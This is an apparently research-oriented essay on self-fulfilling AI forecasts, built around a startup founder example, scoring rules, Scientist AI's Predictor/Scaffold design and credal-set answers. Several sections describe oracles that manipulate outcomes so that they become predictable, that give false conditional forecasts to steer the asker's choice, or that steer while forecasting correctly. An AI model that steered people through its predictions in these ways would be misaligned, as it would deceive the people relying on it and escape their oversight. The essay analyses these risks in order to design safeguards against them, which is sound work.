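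The founder's chances depend heavily on where the process starts. If it starts from a number chosen at random between 0 and 1, it ends at 0.1 four times out of five. An oracle whose first data come from startups that never received a forecast would start near the baseline of 0.4 and move down to 0.1, so she would probably fail even though the oracle has no preference for failure.

### An oracle that doesn't know its own influence

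Treutlein and Hudson include among these procedures a version of Armstrong's "backwards-facing oracle", which fits its report to past outcomes. They show that any answer its reports converge to is self-consistent. But a simulation of a similar oracle shows a gap in this guarantee.

In the simulation, the oracle predicts a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome varies randomly around a value that depends on the prediction. The oracle starts with a random number and then always predicts the average of the outcomes it has seen. The two self-consistent predictions are −2, which is unstable because the value there rises twice as fast as the prediction, and 4, which is stable. Of 1,000 runs, each with 10,000 predictions, 69.3% settled at 4. The other 30.7% fell to the lower limit of −5 and stayed there.

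The prediction of −5 isn't self-consistent, because the outcome that follows is −8. The oracle would have predicted still lower numbers if it could. An oracle that announces probabilities can't get stuck this way, because the frequency of successes always lies between 0 and 1. This can happen with prices or profits, where an oracle may be unable to announce the value its last announcement produced.

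The runs that settled at 4 show that the oracle wasn't selecting for predictable outcomes, because outcomes there vary so much that the average squared error is 16, compared with 1 at the other self-consistent prediction. A second oracle in the same simulation tried each whole number from −5 to 5 repeatedly and kept the one with the smallest average error. It chose −2 in about half of its runs and −3 in the others, with an average squared error of 1 in both cases. A third oracle, which could choose in steps of 0.1, always picked 2.5, where the simulation's designer had made the outcome perfectly predictable to represent a message that tricks its readers or hacks the system. So the oracles that compared the results of different predictions were far more accurate, but the third achieved this through manipulation.

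### Ways a preference could return

Even if the outcome is held fixed in each training step, the finished oracle may still have a preference. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a developer who switches to policy gradients, which try out different reports and reinforce those that earned high scores. Those scores include the effects of the reports on the outcome, so for the founder this method would favour 0 and 1. A developer can also reintroduce the preference unintentionally. Suppose she trains a hundred oracles with different settings, holding the outcome fixed each time, and keeps the one with the highest total score. An oracle that settled at 0.9 scores 0.82 per startup. If an unusual setting produced one that always announces 1, it would score 0.90, and she would keep that one instead.

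Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds economic competition to the list. Customers may prefer the oracle with the better record, even if its record is better because its forecasts made their subjects more predictable. An oracle trained only on historical data might also generalise in an unintended way when it first makes forecasts that people read.

People argued about this last possibility in 2019, after Demski wrote a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that learns by small corrections to answer questions about the future. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that such a machine wouldn't make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. If it represented itself at all, it would do so as it would any other object in the world, and it couldn't use its own answer as a premise while it was still working that answer out. The AI safety researcher Evan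 Hubinger replied that training tends to produce simple models, so a model would reuse its own prediction machinery to represent the machine making the predictions, rather than store the same information twice.

Lukas Finnveden argued that if an oracle's forecasts affect the outcomes on which it is later trained, training will tend to select a model that finds self-consistent answers, because such a model makes better predictions. John_Maxwell answered that this holds only if the training data include such outcomes. Finnveden agreed that the behaviour would probably not appear if the developers trained the model only on events it couldn't affect and then stopped training. A developer can check whether the training data include outcomes that the forecasts affected. They do if the oracle learns each year from startups that read its previous forecasts.

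Demski's own example is an asker who often does what the machine predicts, as long as she can see how to do it. At first the machine predicts her ordinary habits. She follows some of the predictions, which makes her a little more regular. The machine then learns the new pattern, particularly the predictions that worked well as suggestions, and she becomes more regular still. Without anyone designing it, the machine and the person together move towards a very predictable way of life. Demski adds that a machine that anticipated this process could jump straight to its end result.

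This is a stronger challenge than a flaw in the training software, because it can arise even when every correction holds the outcome fixed. The convergence results take the reaction function as given, so they have little bearing on an asker whose reaction function changes as she learns from the oracle which predictions are easy to follow. But Demski's argument depends on someone who is inclined to follow predictions and asks repeatedly. The founder asks once, and her investors mostly react to what they read about the company's chances.

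A preference can also take the form of a belief. Another commenter in the discussion imagined a machine with only a rough idea of itself: that the metal box on the desk picks whichever self-fulfilling prophecy serves some purpose. Suppose the founder's oracle believes that the box always announces the lowest self-consistent answer. It works out that investors will read 0.1, concludes that the chance of success is 0.1 and announces that number, which confirms the belief. If it had believed that the box always announces the highest, it would have announced 0.9 and been equally right. This requires no reward for steering, and the forecasts would contain no errors to reveal the belief.

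### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson instead asks for forecasts conditional on what the asker does. Suppose the founder's probability of success is 0.5 if she launches this year and 0.25 if she waits. She wants to know both numbers so that she can pick the better plan. Once she has picked one, its forecast has no further influence, so a proper scoring rule might seem to work again.

Scoring doesn't always keep a single oracle honest. Under the logarithmic score, honest forecasts lead the asker to launch, and the oracle earns −0.69 on average. If it instead gives a false forecast of 0.2 for launching, she waits. The outcome is then easier to predict, and the oracle's honest forecast for waiting earns −0.56 on average. Othman and Sandholm devised this example and proved in 2010 that the problem affects every symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats no outcome as better than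 another. No such rule both keeps a single oracle honest and always lets the asker take the action she prefers.

Hudson's solution is to question at least two oracles and pay each the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. With two oracles and the quadratic score, the first one receives

2(p₂ − q)² − 2(p₁ − q)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are their forecasts for the plan the founder chose and q is that plan's true probability. The predictability terms have cancelled. If one oracle steers her towards the more predictable plan, both scores rise by the same amount, and neither gains anything.

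The founder also needs a rule for when the forecasts disagree. In Hudson's main version, she believes the most favourable forecast for each plan and picks the plan that then looks best. If one oracle gives launching a chance of 0.2, the other can correctly say 0.5. She then launches, and under the logarithmic version the honest oracle gains 0.22 on average from the liar. If one oracle overstates the chance for waiting, the other can forecast it honestly without changing her choice, and again gains from the liar. Hudson proves that when all the oracles know the true probabilities, they are honest about the best plan in every equilibrium, and she chooses that plan.

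The incentive to be honest is weaker for plans the founder doesn't choose, because forecasts for those plans are never tested. Extreme lies are still risky, since another oracle may profit from getting her to choose the plan that was lied about. If she is willing to choose at random among several acceptable plans, the incentive extends to all of them, and she never has to risk choosing a terrible one. Hudson also shows that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this result, so training on accuracy alone is unlikely to produce it by luck.

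Hudson tested the method with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the probability of each outcome after each action. A simulated asker with random preferences tended to choose the actions that looked best to her. In the comparison group, the training was designed to let each model improve its score by influencing her choice. These models became the most accurate about the action she took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the asker stopped benefiting from further training. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy across all actions and her benefit kept rising.

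A second test started with models that had already learned to steer. Zero-sum training between two different predictions from the same model removed the steering faster and more fully than training in which the model's predictions had no influence. Hudson suspects this is because the asker tried a wider range of actions. The experiment shows that the method works in a small artificial world that rewards steering, but not how often ordinary training produces steering.

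### What the operators have to observe

Hudson's method requires that a forecast affect the outcome only through the actions. In the paper's example, a professor asks about nearby restaurants without specifying the meal. An oracle could predict that a particular restaurant will disappoint him, which makes him order something cheap there and so be disappointed. More detailed actions reduce any other influence the forecast has, and Hudson shows that searching a very long list of actions needs few comparisons. But someone has to write the list, and the operators have to see which action occurred.

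People's reactions to a published forecast are harder to list than the founder's plans. A forecast for "launch this year" may still change how hard her staff work after the launch, or whether investors stay for the next round. To apply the method to the self-referential reading, the operators would need to describe how all of these people respond, in enough detail that the forecast could not affect the outcome in any other way.

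Competition doesn't work without the conditions. Suppose two oracles forecast the startup's success, and the operators publish the average. If both forecast 0.9, each receives zero. If one switches to 0.5, the published number becomes 0.7 and the chance of success falls to 0.67. The switcher is now closer to the truth than its rival and gains about 0.04. The predictability terms still cancel, but each oracle can now gain by moving the chance of success away from its rival's forecast.

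The operators could instead treat the announcement as the action. They would ask two oracles the question on its conditional reading, score them against each other, keep the forecasts private and publish a single number. Because the operators know what they published, they need to observe only whether the company succeeds, not how investors and staff respond. But they have to decide what they want from the announcement. If they care only about success, honest oracles will lead them to publish 1, which is five percentage points too high. If they want the published number to be accurate, they still have to choose between 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.

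## The view that the answer should be picked by a rule published in advance

When several numbers would each be accurate if published, operators could have their system choose among them by a rule they set before anyone asks a question. Bengio and colleagues design Scientist AI this way. They divide the oracle into a Predictor, which only estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, ordinary software that selects what to release. People write the Scaffold's criteria in advance, and auditors can check whether it followed them.

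### Why the Predictor has nothing to choose

For the founder's question, the system could work like this:

1. The Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely success would be if the system released 0, then 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The Predictor replies with the values of g, such as 0.31 for a release of 0.4.
2. The Scaffold looks for values that reproduce themselves, and finds 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9.
3. It picks one of them using its published criteria.
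4. It asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event would be if it released this number, and how likely the event would be if it released nothing. If the release would raise the risk by a set amount or more, the Scaffold outputs the symbol "noprediction" instead.

Each question in the first step has one correct reply. The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a starting assumption (the prior) and a set of data. In symbols, the target is

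P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n),

where P₀ is the prior, D_n is a dataset of n records, x is whatever the question takes as given and y is the event. The prior and the data stay the same throughout training, so each question has a single answer, provided that x has a probability above zero. If the question supposes that the system has released 0.4, this is just one more thing it takes as given.

Only the Scaffold has to find a self-consistent answer, a value q that satisfies

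q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)),

where Q is the Predictor's estimate and Q̃ is what the Scaffold releases. This is g(p) = p again, and Bengio and colleagues note that it may have several solutions or none. If there are none, the Scaffold can release a value for which the gap between the two sides, called the residual, is about as small as possible. In the earlier example of a development fund that pays out only below 0.5, the residual is 0.21 at 0.49 and 0.20 at 0.50. The Scaffold would release 0.50, the fund would refuse to pay, and the startup's chance would be 0.3 instead of 0.7.

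The Predictor should also have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. *The Case for Scientist AI*, by LawZero, which is developing the system, illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. To avoid rewarding this, the developers train the Predictor on a fixed dataset, and the effects of its released predictions never feed back into that training run. If the founder's company later fails, the failure can enter a new dataset as an ordinary record. Developers are also not allowed to choose between versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release, which rules out training a hundred oracles and keeping the one with the best record.

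### Steering with correct forecasts

An example from Bengio and colleagues shows how much power choosing the answer can give the Scaffold. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and its chance of moving up equals the released prediction if that prediction is between 1/4 and 3/4. Any prediction in this range is therefore correct. But software that released 3/4 whenever the number was below 100, and 1/4 whenever it was above, would drive the number to 100 and keep it nearby while making only correct predictions.

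A Predictor that meets their neutrality condition cannot steer towards a target like 100 in this way. The Scaffold does not have to meet that condition, so they require all its choices to follow "explicit, audited criteria" instead. They list these as acceptable:

- the Predictor's score on its training objective
- its calibration on the training data
- the size of the residual
- fixed sets of evaluation tests
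- the Predictor's own estimates of harm, for example by preferring the answer with the lower predicted probability of the harmful event

In the founder's case, only the estimates of harm distinguish the three answers. The training score, the calibration and the tests can't, because they all describe the Predictor, and the same Predictor gives all three answers (0.1, 0.8 and 0.9). The residual can't either, because it is zero for each.

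### What the developers ask during training

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) described the training question four months before the paper by Bengio and colleagues. In this conditional reading, the developers ask the system how likely an event would be "if you were to output q" and repeat the question with different values of q, while acknowledging that the system may in fact answer differently.

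Heitzig describes the proposal differently, as one that uses only counterfactual questions. Heitzig's simplest version would ask how likely the event is if the answer is deleted or has no effect on the world. For the founder, that question has the single answer 0.4, whereas the question in Fornasiere and colleagues' text has a different answer for each q. Heitzig objects that the premise is false for anyone who reads the answer. This objection is much weaker against Fornasiere and colleagues' text, because the premise is true if the system releases the q it was asked about. The confusion is understandable. Fornasiere and colleagues credit the idea to Armstrong and O'Rorke, whose oracle describes a world where nobody reads its answer, and an earlier paper on Scientist AI did suggest supposing that the output was deleted.

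Fornasiere and colleagues call the accurate evaluation of these questions an open problem. One difficulty, which Heitzig also raises, is that people observe only what follows the answer they release. If the Scaffold gave every founder the answer 0.9, nobody would see what happens after an answer of 0.4. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding to the training data small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes and the results are known.

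In a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the system could choose between several self-consistent answers without considering their consequences, by picking the one that "commits the least about the future". They don't define this, but a natural measure is entropy, which is highest when the outcome is most uncertain. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain.

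### Each rule applied to the founder

The table compares this suggestion with other possible rules. Bengio and colleagues measure changes in the risk of harm in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p).

| Rule | Value at 0.1 | Value at 0.8 | Value at 0.9 | Answer released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest residual | 0 | 0 | 0 | three-way tie |
| Lowest chance of failure | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
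| Highest entropy (bits) | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.8 |
| Nearest to the baseline of 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Nearest to the baseline in log-odds | 1.79 | 1.79 | 2.60 | tie between 0.1 and 0.8 |
| Stable (slope of g below 1) | 0.49 | 1.17 | 0.79 | tie between 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Widest basin | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Rounding would give the Scaffold even more answers to choose from. If it accepted any whole percentage that reproduces itself to the nearest percentage point, it would have fifteen candidates: 10% and every whole percentage from 78% to 91%. The founder's curve is so close to the diagonal in that upper range that rounding removes the difference.

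A rule that releases the answer with the lowest chance of harm gives the founder the answer she would like only if the harmful event is failure. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of harmful event to people because they consider it normative. Suppose investors put in €10 million after hearing that the chance of success is 0.9, €8 million after hearing 0.8 and only €500,000 after hearing 0.1. If the harmful event is a loss of more than €1 million, its probability is 0.1 when the answer is 0.9, 0.2 when the answer is 0.8, and zero when the answer is 0.1, because investors can then lose at most €500,000. The same rule would therefore release 0.1.

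The check in the fourth step can also override the choice. If failure is the harmful event, releasing 0.1 raises the odds of failure from 1.5 to 9, an increase of 1.79 in log-odds. If the threshold were below 1.79, the Scaffold would withhold the number, and the founder's chance of success would stay at 0.4. Bengio and colleagues assume that silence is the cautious option, and say that cases where silence carries its own risks need separate analysis. The founder's case may be one of them, since silence leaves her with a 60% chance of failure, while releasing 0.9 would reduce it to 10%.

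Choosing the answer with the **highest entropy** treats success and failure alike. It works well in the example of the moving number, where the Scaffold would always release 1/2 and the number would wander without direction. It also favors less predictable outcomes, whereas proper scoring rules reward an oracle for making outcomes predictable. But for the founder it selects 0.8, the unstable answer, which is a drawback if she may ask again.

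The result also depends on how she words the question. Suppose she asks for separate probabilities of failure, modest success and a large sale. If the oracle announces a 0.8 chance of success, any success will be modest. If it announces 0.9, a success is equally likely to be modest or a large sale. The entropy is then about 0.72 bits at 0.8 and 1.37 bits at 0.9, so the rule now selects 0.9.

**Picking the answer nearest to the baseline** disturbs the world least, in one sense, but the table shows that which answer is nearest depends on how one measures distance. Heitzig objects to a similar rule for oracles that report intervals because it ignores where re-asking leads. If the founder's baseline were 0.6, the nearest stable answer would be 0.9, even though re-asking from 0.6 ends at 0.1.

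**Stability.** Stability needs a second criterion to break the tie, because 0.1 and 0.9 are both stable. Choosing the stable answer with the lowest chance of failure gives 0.9. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) instead selects the smallest stable fixed point in its model of traders. For the founder, that rule would give 0.1. The paper first proves that its model always has at least one stable fixed point, since otherwise the rule might select nothing.

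### What game theorists have tried

The mathematician John Nash argued in 1950 that a rational prediction of how people play a game should be unique, that the players should be able to use it, and that knowing it should not lead them to act differently. All three of the founder's answers meet the last two conditions. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) asks how a prediction can also be unique when a game has several equilibria, and discusses John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general method for choosing one, published in 1988.

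Two of their criteria are payoff dominance and risk dominance. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if every player does better in it than in any other. It is risk dominant if it is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. In the earlier game with two investors, if the project's quality θ is 0.4, both investing is payoff dominant, because each gains 0.4. But anyone who invests alone loses 0.6, so an investor who thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out expects to lose 0.1 by investing. Both staying out is therefore risk dominant. It was also the outcome that remained when the investors had small private errors about θ.

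The two criteria also favour different answers in the founder's case. Payoff dominance favours 0.9 if she, her staff and her investors all gain from success. Risk dominance can't be applied exactly without a full description of the investors' game, but the width of the basins is a rough guide and favours 0.1. Van Damme concludes that the different requirements for a convincing equilibrium can easily conflict.

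A fixed procedure can still produce one answer per game. *General Social Agents* (2025) used a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's method to get a single prediction for each game in a large collection. Among games with several symmetric equilibria, in which all players use the same strategy, the method selected a payoff-dominant one in 328 cases and a risk-dominant one in 1,026. People may not behave this way, however. In an experiment reported in *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium which Is Neither Payoff Nor Risk Dominant?*, one equilibrium was both payoff dominant and risk dominant, but only half the subjects chose the corresponding strategy.

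Those subjects had no oracle to tell them what the others would do. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that people can coordinate without talking if one option stands out to all of them. He called such an option a focal point. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station might both go to the big clock. A public forecast can make any of the founder's answers stand out.

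*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) analyses signals that suggest an action to each player. The suggestions form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring her own while the others follow theirs. Any random mixture of ordinary equilibria qualifies. A coin that told both investors to invest on heads and stay out on tails would therefore be worth obeying every time, even though both are worse off on tails than on heads. An announcement of 0.1 can work like tails. Investors have good reason to follow it, and it comes true, but a better announcement was available.

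The Scaffold could even toss a coin to choose between 0.1 and 0.9. The founder's average chance would then be 0.5, which is higher than if it gave no answer. Nobody would have picked the result in her case, though somebody would still have set the odds.

Without a written rule, one of the answers still gets chosen. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) suggests that details such as the timing, scale and interface of a deployment may determine which equilibrium people reach. It uses the term "equilibrium selection risk" for the possibility that a deployment moves them to a worse one. It also discusses which equilibria are likely to last when people's behaviour includes small random errors. In the founder's case, 0.1 is more likely to last, because expectations would have to rise by 70 percentage points to leave it but fall by only 10 to leave 0.9. But this process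 can take extremely long to settle, and she asks only once, so it may not determine the answer she gets.

Changing the investors' situation may work better than choosing an announcement for them. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) studies players who can scout one another's planned actions. It proves that, as the model approaches an ideal limit, play in every equilibrium almost always ends in the payoff-dominant outcome. If the founder's investors could see one another's provisional commitments, they might reach the good outcome without the Scaffold's help.

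### Who makes the choice

Bengio and colleagues want any agency exercised when an answer is released to be explicit and audited, not hidden in the Predictor. Heitzig is stricter, and thinks any rule by which the system picks one self-consistent value gives it discretion that a capable system might learn to use to favour outcomes it prefers.

A complete rule takes discretion away from the software. If the rule is to release the stable answer with the lowest chance of failure, the Scaffold has to tell this founder 0.9, and an auditor who has the curve can repeat the calculation. The people who write the rule don't know which companies will ask, so they can't easily favour a friend. But they have decided in advance what will happen to every company with several self-consistent answers. This gives them more influence than an oracle that chooses case by case, although others can see and challenge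 that influence more easily.

The list of acceptable criteria isn't a complete rule, because it doesn't rank them. Operators could wait to see the curve, then choose the answer with the lowest chance of failure for one startup and the answer nearest the baseline for its rival. To prevent this, they would have to publish in advance the order of the criteria, which event counts as harmful, how distance is measured and the final tie-break.

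They would also have to publish settings that look purely technical. In Bengio and colleagues' design, a released prediction is a binary fraction with a fixed number of digits, so it cannot exactly equal 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9. Suppose the Scaffold compares each possible release with a more precise estimate of the outcome, and picks the one with the smallest residual. With eight binary digits it would release 205/256, or about 0.801, and with nine it would release 461/512, or about 0.900. An engineer who set the number of digits would therefore have chosen between 0.8 and 0.9, perhaps without noticing.

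Publishing the rule may change how people react to the answer. If investors know that the Scaffold always releases the most hopeful self-consistent answer, they know that 0.9 may not have been the only accurate number. Some might take that number less seriously, which would lower g and could remove the high answers. Others would reason, as in Aumann's model, that they should follow the announcement if everyone else does. The Predictor therefore has to estimate g for an audience that knows the rule.

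The most serious problem is that the rule depends on the accuracy of the curve the Predictor supplies. Suppose the Predictor underestimates the founder's chance by half a percentage point for announcements between about 0.8 and 0.9. The Scaffold then finds only one self-consistent answer, 0.1, and releases it under every rule in the table. Her chance falls to 0.1, as forecast, so the outcome doesn't reveal the error. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor, but their argument concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it gives little protection to the founder, whom one small error is enough to harm.

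If the curve is right, the objection about who writes the rule matters most when people want different outcomes. Almost everyone who reads the founder's forecast would prefer 0.9, so a rule that selects it needs little defence. But suppose the bandwagon effect in an election is so strong that published figures of 42% and 58% for candidate A would both come true. If the rule is to minimise harm, whoever writes it must say which candidate is more harmful. Supporters of both candidates might more readily accept a rule that selects the figure closest to the result A would get without a poll, but in the founder's case that rule selects 0.1.

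## The view that the oracle should report a set of probabilities

Even with a published rule, the people who write it decide which of the three self-consistent answers the founder gets. Heitzig proposes that nobody should choose among the correct answers. Instead, the oracle would report a set of probabilities, known as a credal set, and a mathematical rule would determine the whole set. The report could still influence what people do, which Heitzig accepts because people consult an oracle to be informed and therefore to act differently.

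### When a set of numbers comes true

An oracle that reports sets has to know how people would react to each of them. Write f(C) for the startup's chance of success once everybody has read the set C. If C contains a single number p, then f(C) is just g(p). For other sets, Heitzig supplies an invented formula:

f(C) = (1 − λw) g(m) + λw × 0.4, with λ = 0.6.

Here w is the distance between the smallest and largest numbers in C, and m is the point halfway between them. The founder and her investors react to the middle of the range, but ambiguity unsettles them, so a wider range pulls the chance of success closer to the baseline of 0.4. The strength of this pull is λ. Suppose the oracle announces [0.1, 0.9], meaning every number from 0.1 to 0.9. Then m is 0.5, w is 0.8 and g(0.5) is about 0.417, so the chance of success is 0.52 × 0.417 + 0.48 × 0.4, or about 0.41.

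An obvious test for a set C is whether it contains the probability that results from announcing it, so that f(C) ∈ C. The range [0.3, 0.8] passes, because announcing it leads to a probability of about 0.45. But [0, 1] always passes too, and the founder learns nothing from it. The oracle can't avoid needlessly wide answers by reporting the smallest set that passes, because there isn't one. Both {0.1} and {0.9} pass, so a smallest set would have to fit inside both. Only the empty set does, and it fails the test because it contains no probability. The oracle would still have to choose between 0.1 and 0.9.

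The test also doesn't account for how readers act on a set of probabilities. A pessimistic investor who reads [0.3, 0.8] may act as if the oracle had announced 0.3. The answer gives investors no reason not to do this, and if they all do, the chance falls to 0.22, which is outside the range.

Heitzig therefore sets a stricter condition. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

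People may act as if the oracle had announced only C′, which can be any part of the announced set C. C must contain every probability that can result, and no others. The requirement that it contain no others rules out [0, 1] for the founder, because no announcement can raise her chance above 0.95 or lower it below 0.05.

The range [0.1, 0.9] is strongly self-consistent. Announcing single numbers from 0.1 to 0.9 produces every probability in that range and none outside it. Announcing a wider part of the range produces a weighted average of one of these probabilities and 0.4, which is also in the range.

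The empty set counts as a part of every set. Heitzig takes f(∅) to be the reaction when the oracle gives no answer, which is the baseline of 0.4. Every strongly self-consistent set must therefore contain 0.4. The set {0.1} no longer qualifies, because its part {0.1} leads to 0.1 but the empty set leads to 0.4.

### Why there is a smallest answer

Let F(C) be the set of all probabilities that can result when people act on some part of C. A set C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C, which makes it a fixed point of F. Enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because every part of the smaller set is also part of the larger one. Bronisław Knaster and Alfred Tarski showed that an operator with this property always has a smallest fixed point. For the founder's question, the proof begins by calling a set C safe if F(C) lies inside C, meaning that acting on any part of C results in a probability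 that is also in C.

1. The set [0, 1] is safe, so there is at least one safe set. Let M contain the numbers that all safe sets share.
2. M is part of every safe set S, so F(M) is part of F(S), which lies inside S. Since this is true for every safe set, F(M) lies inside M, and M is safe too.
3. Applying F to both sides, F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is also safe. M is part of every safe set, so it is part of F(M).
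4. M and F(M) each contain the other, so they are equal. Every strongly self-consistent set is safe and therefore contains M, which makes M the smallest.

Heitzig's oracle would report M, the least answer. If nobody reacts to the announcement, M contains only the ordinary probability of the event.

Unlike the theorems of 1954, this one does not require people's reactions to be continuous. It covers the development fund that pays out only if the announced probability is below 0.5, a case where no single number is correct. Suppose that the fund judges a set by its midpoint and pays nothing if it hears nothing, so the baseline is 0.3. If the oracle announces 0.3, the fund pays and the probability becomes 0.7. If it announces 0.7, the fund doesn't pay and the probability is 0.3. If it announces {0.3, 0.7}, the midpoint is 0.5, so the fund doesn't pay and the probability is again 0.3, which is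 in the set. The least answer is therefore {0.3, 0.7}.

### Building the founder's answer

The oracle can build the least answer from below by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly. For the founder, the first steps are:

- {0.40}
- {0.31, 0.40}
- {0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.40}

The first step contains only the baseline, 0.40. The second adds 0.31, the result of announcing 0.40. The third adds 0.23, the result of announcing 0.31 alone, and 0.27, the result of announcing the pair {0.31, 0.40}. Announcing 0.31 also gave 0.23 when she re-asked with single numbers. The fourth step contains eleven numbers, from 0.17 to 0.40.

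Each step is finite, but the process may never end. The numbers can approach a limit that none of them reaches, and Heitzig gives an example in which announcing all of them would lead to that missing limit. Allowing only closed sets, which include their limits, fixes this. If similar sets always produce similar reactions, the steps and their limits together form the least closed answer. *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (Caprio, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies uncertainty that evolves over time rather than oracles, but it proves a related result for convex sets of probability distributions. If an update is continuous and gives larger sets for larger starting sets, repeated updating from below and above leads to its smallest and largest fixed points.

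Heitzig carried out the founder's calculation on a fine grid. The least answer contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. It includes the self-consistent number 0.1 but neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The calculation starts from the baseline of 0.4, in the pessimistic basin, and never leaves that basin.

The gaps appear because the rule permits answers with gaps. Heitzig instead attributes them to ambiguity pulling the outcome towards 0.4, beyond what any single number in a narrow set would produce. With these figures that can't be the reason, because for sets between 0.1 and 0.4 the outcome always stays between the results of announcing the set's smallest and largest numbers. The gaps would also remain if ambiguity had no effect. Nothing lies between 0.31 and 0.40, for example, because only ignoring the answer leads to 0.40, while the most hopeful reading of it leads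 to 0.31.

They would be of little use to an investor anyway. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) show in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* that two sets of probabilities always give the same range of expected payoffs if they are identical once their gaps are filled. On that view, the founder's investors can treat the broken answer as [0.10, 0.40].

### Including the optimistic answers

Heitzig distinguishes three senses in which an answer might be unbiased. The least answer is unbiased in two of them, because it leaves the oracle nothing to choose and treats high and low probabilities alike. If the founder asked about failure instead of success, she would get the same set with each probability p replaced by 1 − p. But the least answer is biased in the third sense, because it can leave out self-consistent numbers, as it does with 0.8 and 0.9.

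A variant, the even-handed answer, corrects this. It is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single number. The oracle finds it by applying F repeatedly, starting from these numbers instead of from nothing. This always works because F keeps all the starting numbers. Ignoring the answer still produces the baseline, and each self-consistent number still reproduces itself. For the founder, the starting set is {0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9} and the result is the whole interval [0.10, 0.90].

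In her case this is also the largest strongly self-consistent set, so the even-handed answer is the vaguest one that meets the definition. Applying F repeatedly to [0, 1] gives [0.05, 0.95], then about [0.08, 0.93], and so on down to [0.1, 0.9].

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

Answers become simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. The gaps disappear, and Heitzig proves that two conditions make the least interval easy to find:

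- The reaction function g is continuous and never falls.
- Announcing several numbers together never leads to a probability outside the range of results that they would produce one at a time.

The least interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent number you would reach by re-asking from the baseline. For the founder, this interval is [0.1, 0.4].

Under these conditions, the oracle can work with one number at a time and does not need to represent sets. Any acceptable interval has to contain 0.4, so it must also contain 0.308, the probability that results from announcing 0.4. It must then contain 0.227, and so on down to 0.1. Once the interval reaches from 0.1 to 0.4, no reading of it leads to a probability outside it.

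Heitzig's formula for the founder violates the second condition at the top of the scale. Announcing [0.94, 1] leads to 0.922, which is lower than the 0.928 from announcing 0.94 alone. The founder's least interval is still [0.1, 0.4], because the reaction to any part of it is a weighted average of 0.4 and some other number in the interval.

The table shows what would happen if her baseline were different. The last column uses Heitzig's formula, with ambiguity pulling towards the new baseline.

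| Baseline | Least interval | Chance after announcing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | [0.10, 0.40] | 0.22 |
| 0.79 | [0.10, 0.79] | 0.53 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 alone | 0.80 |
| 0.81 | [0.81, 0.90] | 0.86 |

A baseline of 0.79 puts the startup in the pessimistic basin and gives a very wide interval. At 0.81 the interval is narrow and lies entirely at the optimistic end. An error of two percentage points in the oracle's estimate of the baseline can change the startup's actual chance by more than thirty points.

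Heitzig thinks 0.8 is the right place for a jump because the outcome of re-asking changes there. Heitzig also thinks the answer should leave out equilibria in other basins, because an asker who starts from the baseline will not reach them. That argument suits a founder who keeps asking until the answers settle, but the founder here asks only once. Announcing 0.9 would take her to the optimistic outcome in one step, whatever the baseline was.

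When people react only weakly, the interval is narrow. If each announcement moved the founder's chance a tenth as far from 0.4 as it does now, the answer would be [0.39, 0.40]. In the election with the mild bandwagon effect, the pollster would publish a range from 55% to 56.25%. A reader could treat either range as a single number and lose almost nothing.

### Making the calculation stop

An oracle has to finish its calculation, so Heitzig also restricts the answers to a finite list. For a single probability, the list can consist of intervals whose ends are whole percentages. The oracle rounds each new end outwards, so that the reported interval always contains the exact one. The lower end of the founder's interval then moves through 0.40, 0.30, 0.22, 0.16, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.10, and stops.

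If the founder asks for several probabilities at once, the answer is a region instead of an interval. Heitzig works out its shape for a question with three possible outcomes and a simple linear reaction. The successive single forecasts may spiral towards an equilibrium, jump back and forth across it or approach it from one side. The smallest convex answer is the region that encloses all these forecasts.

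To keep the number of such regions finite, Heitzig allows only shapes whose flat sides face directions on a fixed list. With d probabilities and a list whose length depends on a number k, the rounding moves no point by more than 3d/k. To get within 0.05 for three probabilities, k has to be 180. The proof then guarantees that the calculation stops within about nine trillion steps. It would probably stop much sooner, although each step requires a search through the parts of the current answer.

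### What an investor can do with a range

After the oracle announces [0.1, 0.9], the startup has a single chance, about 0.41, rather than a range. The oracle has to estimate f for this set to know that the set is strongly self-consistent, so it can produce this number but doesn't report it.

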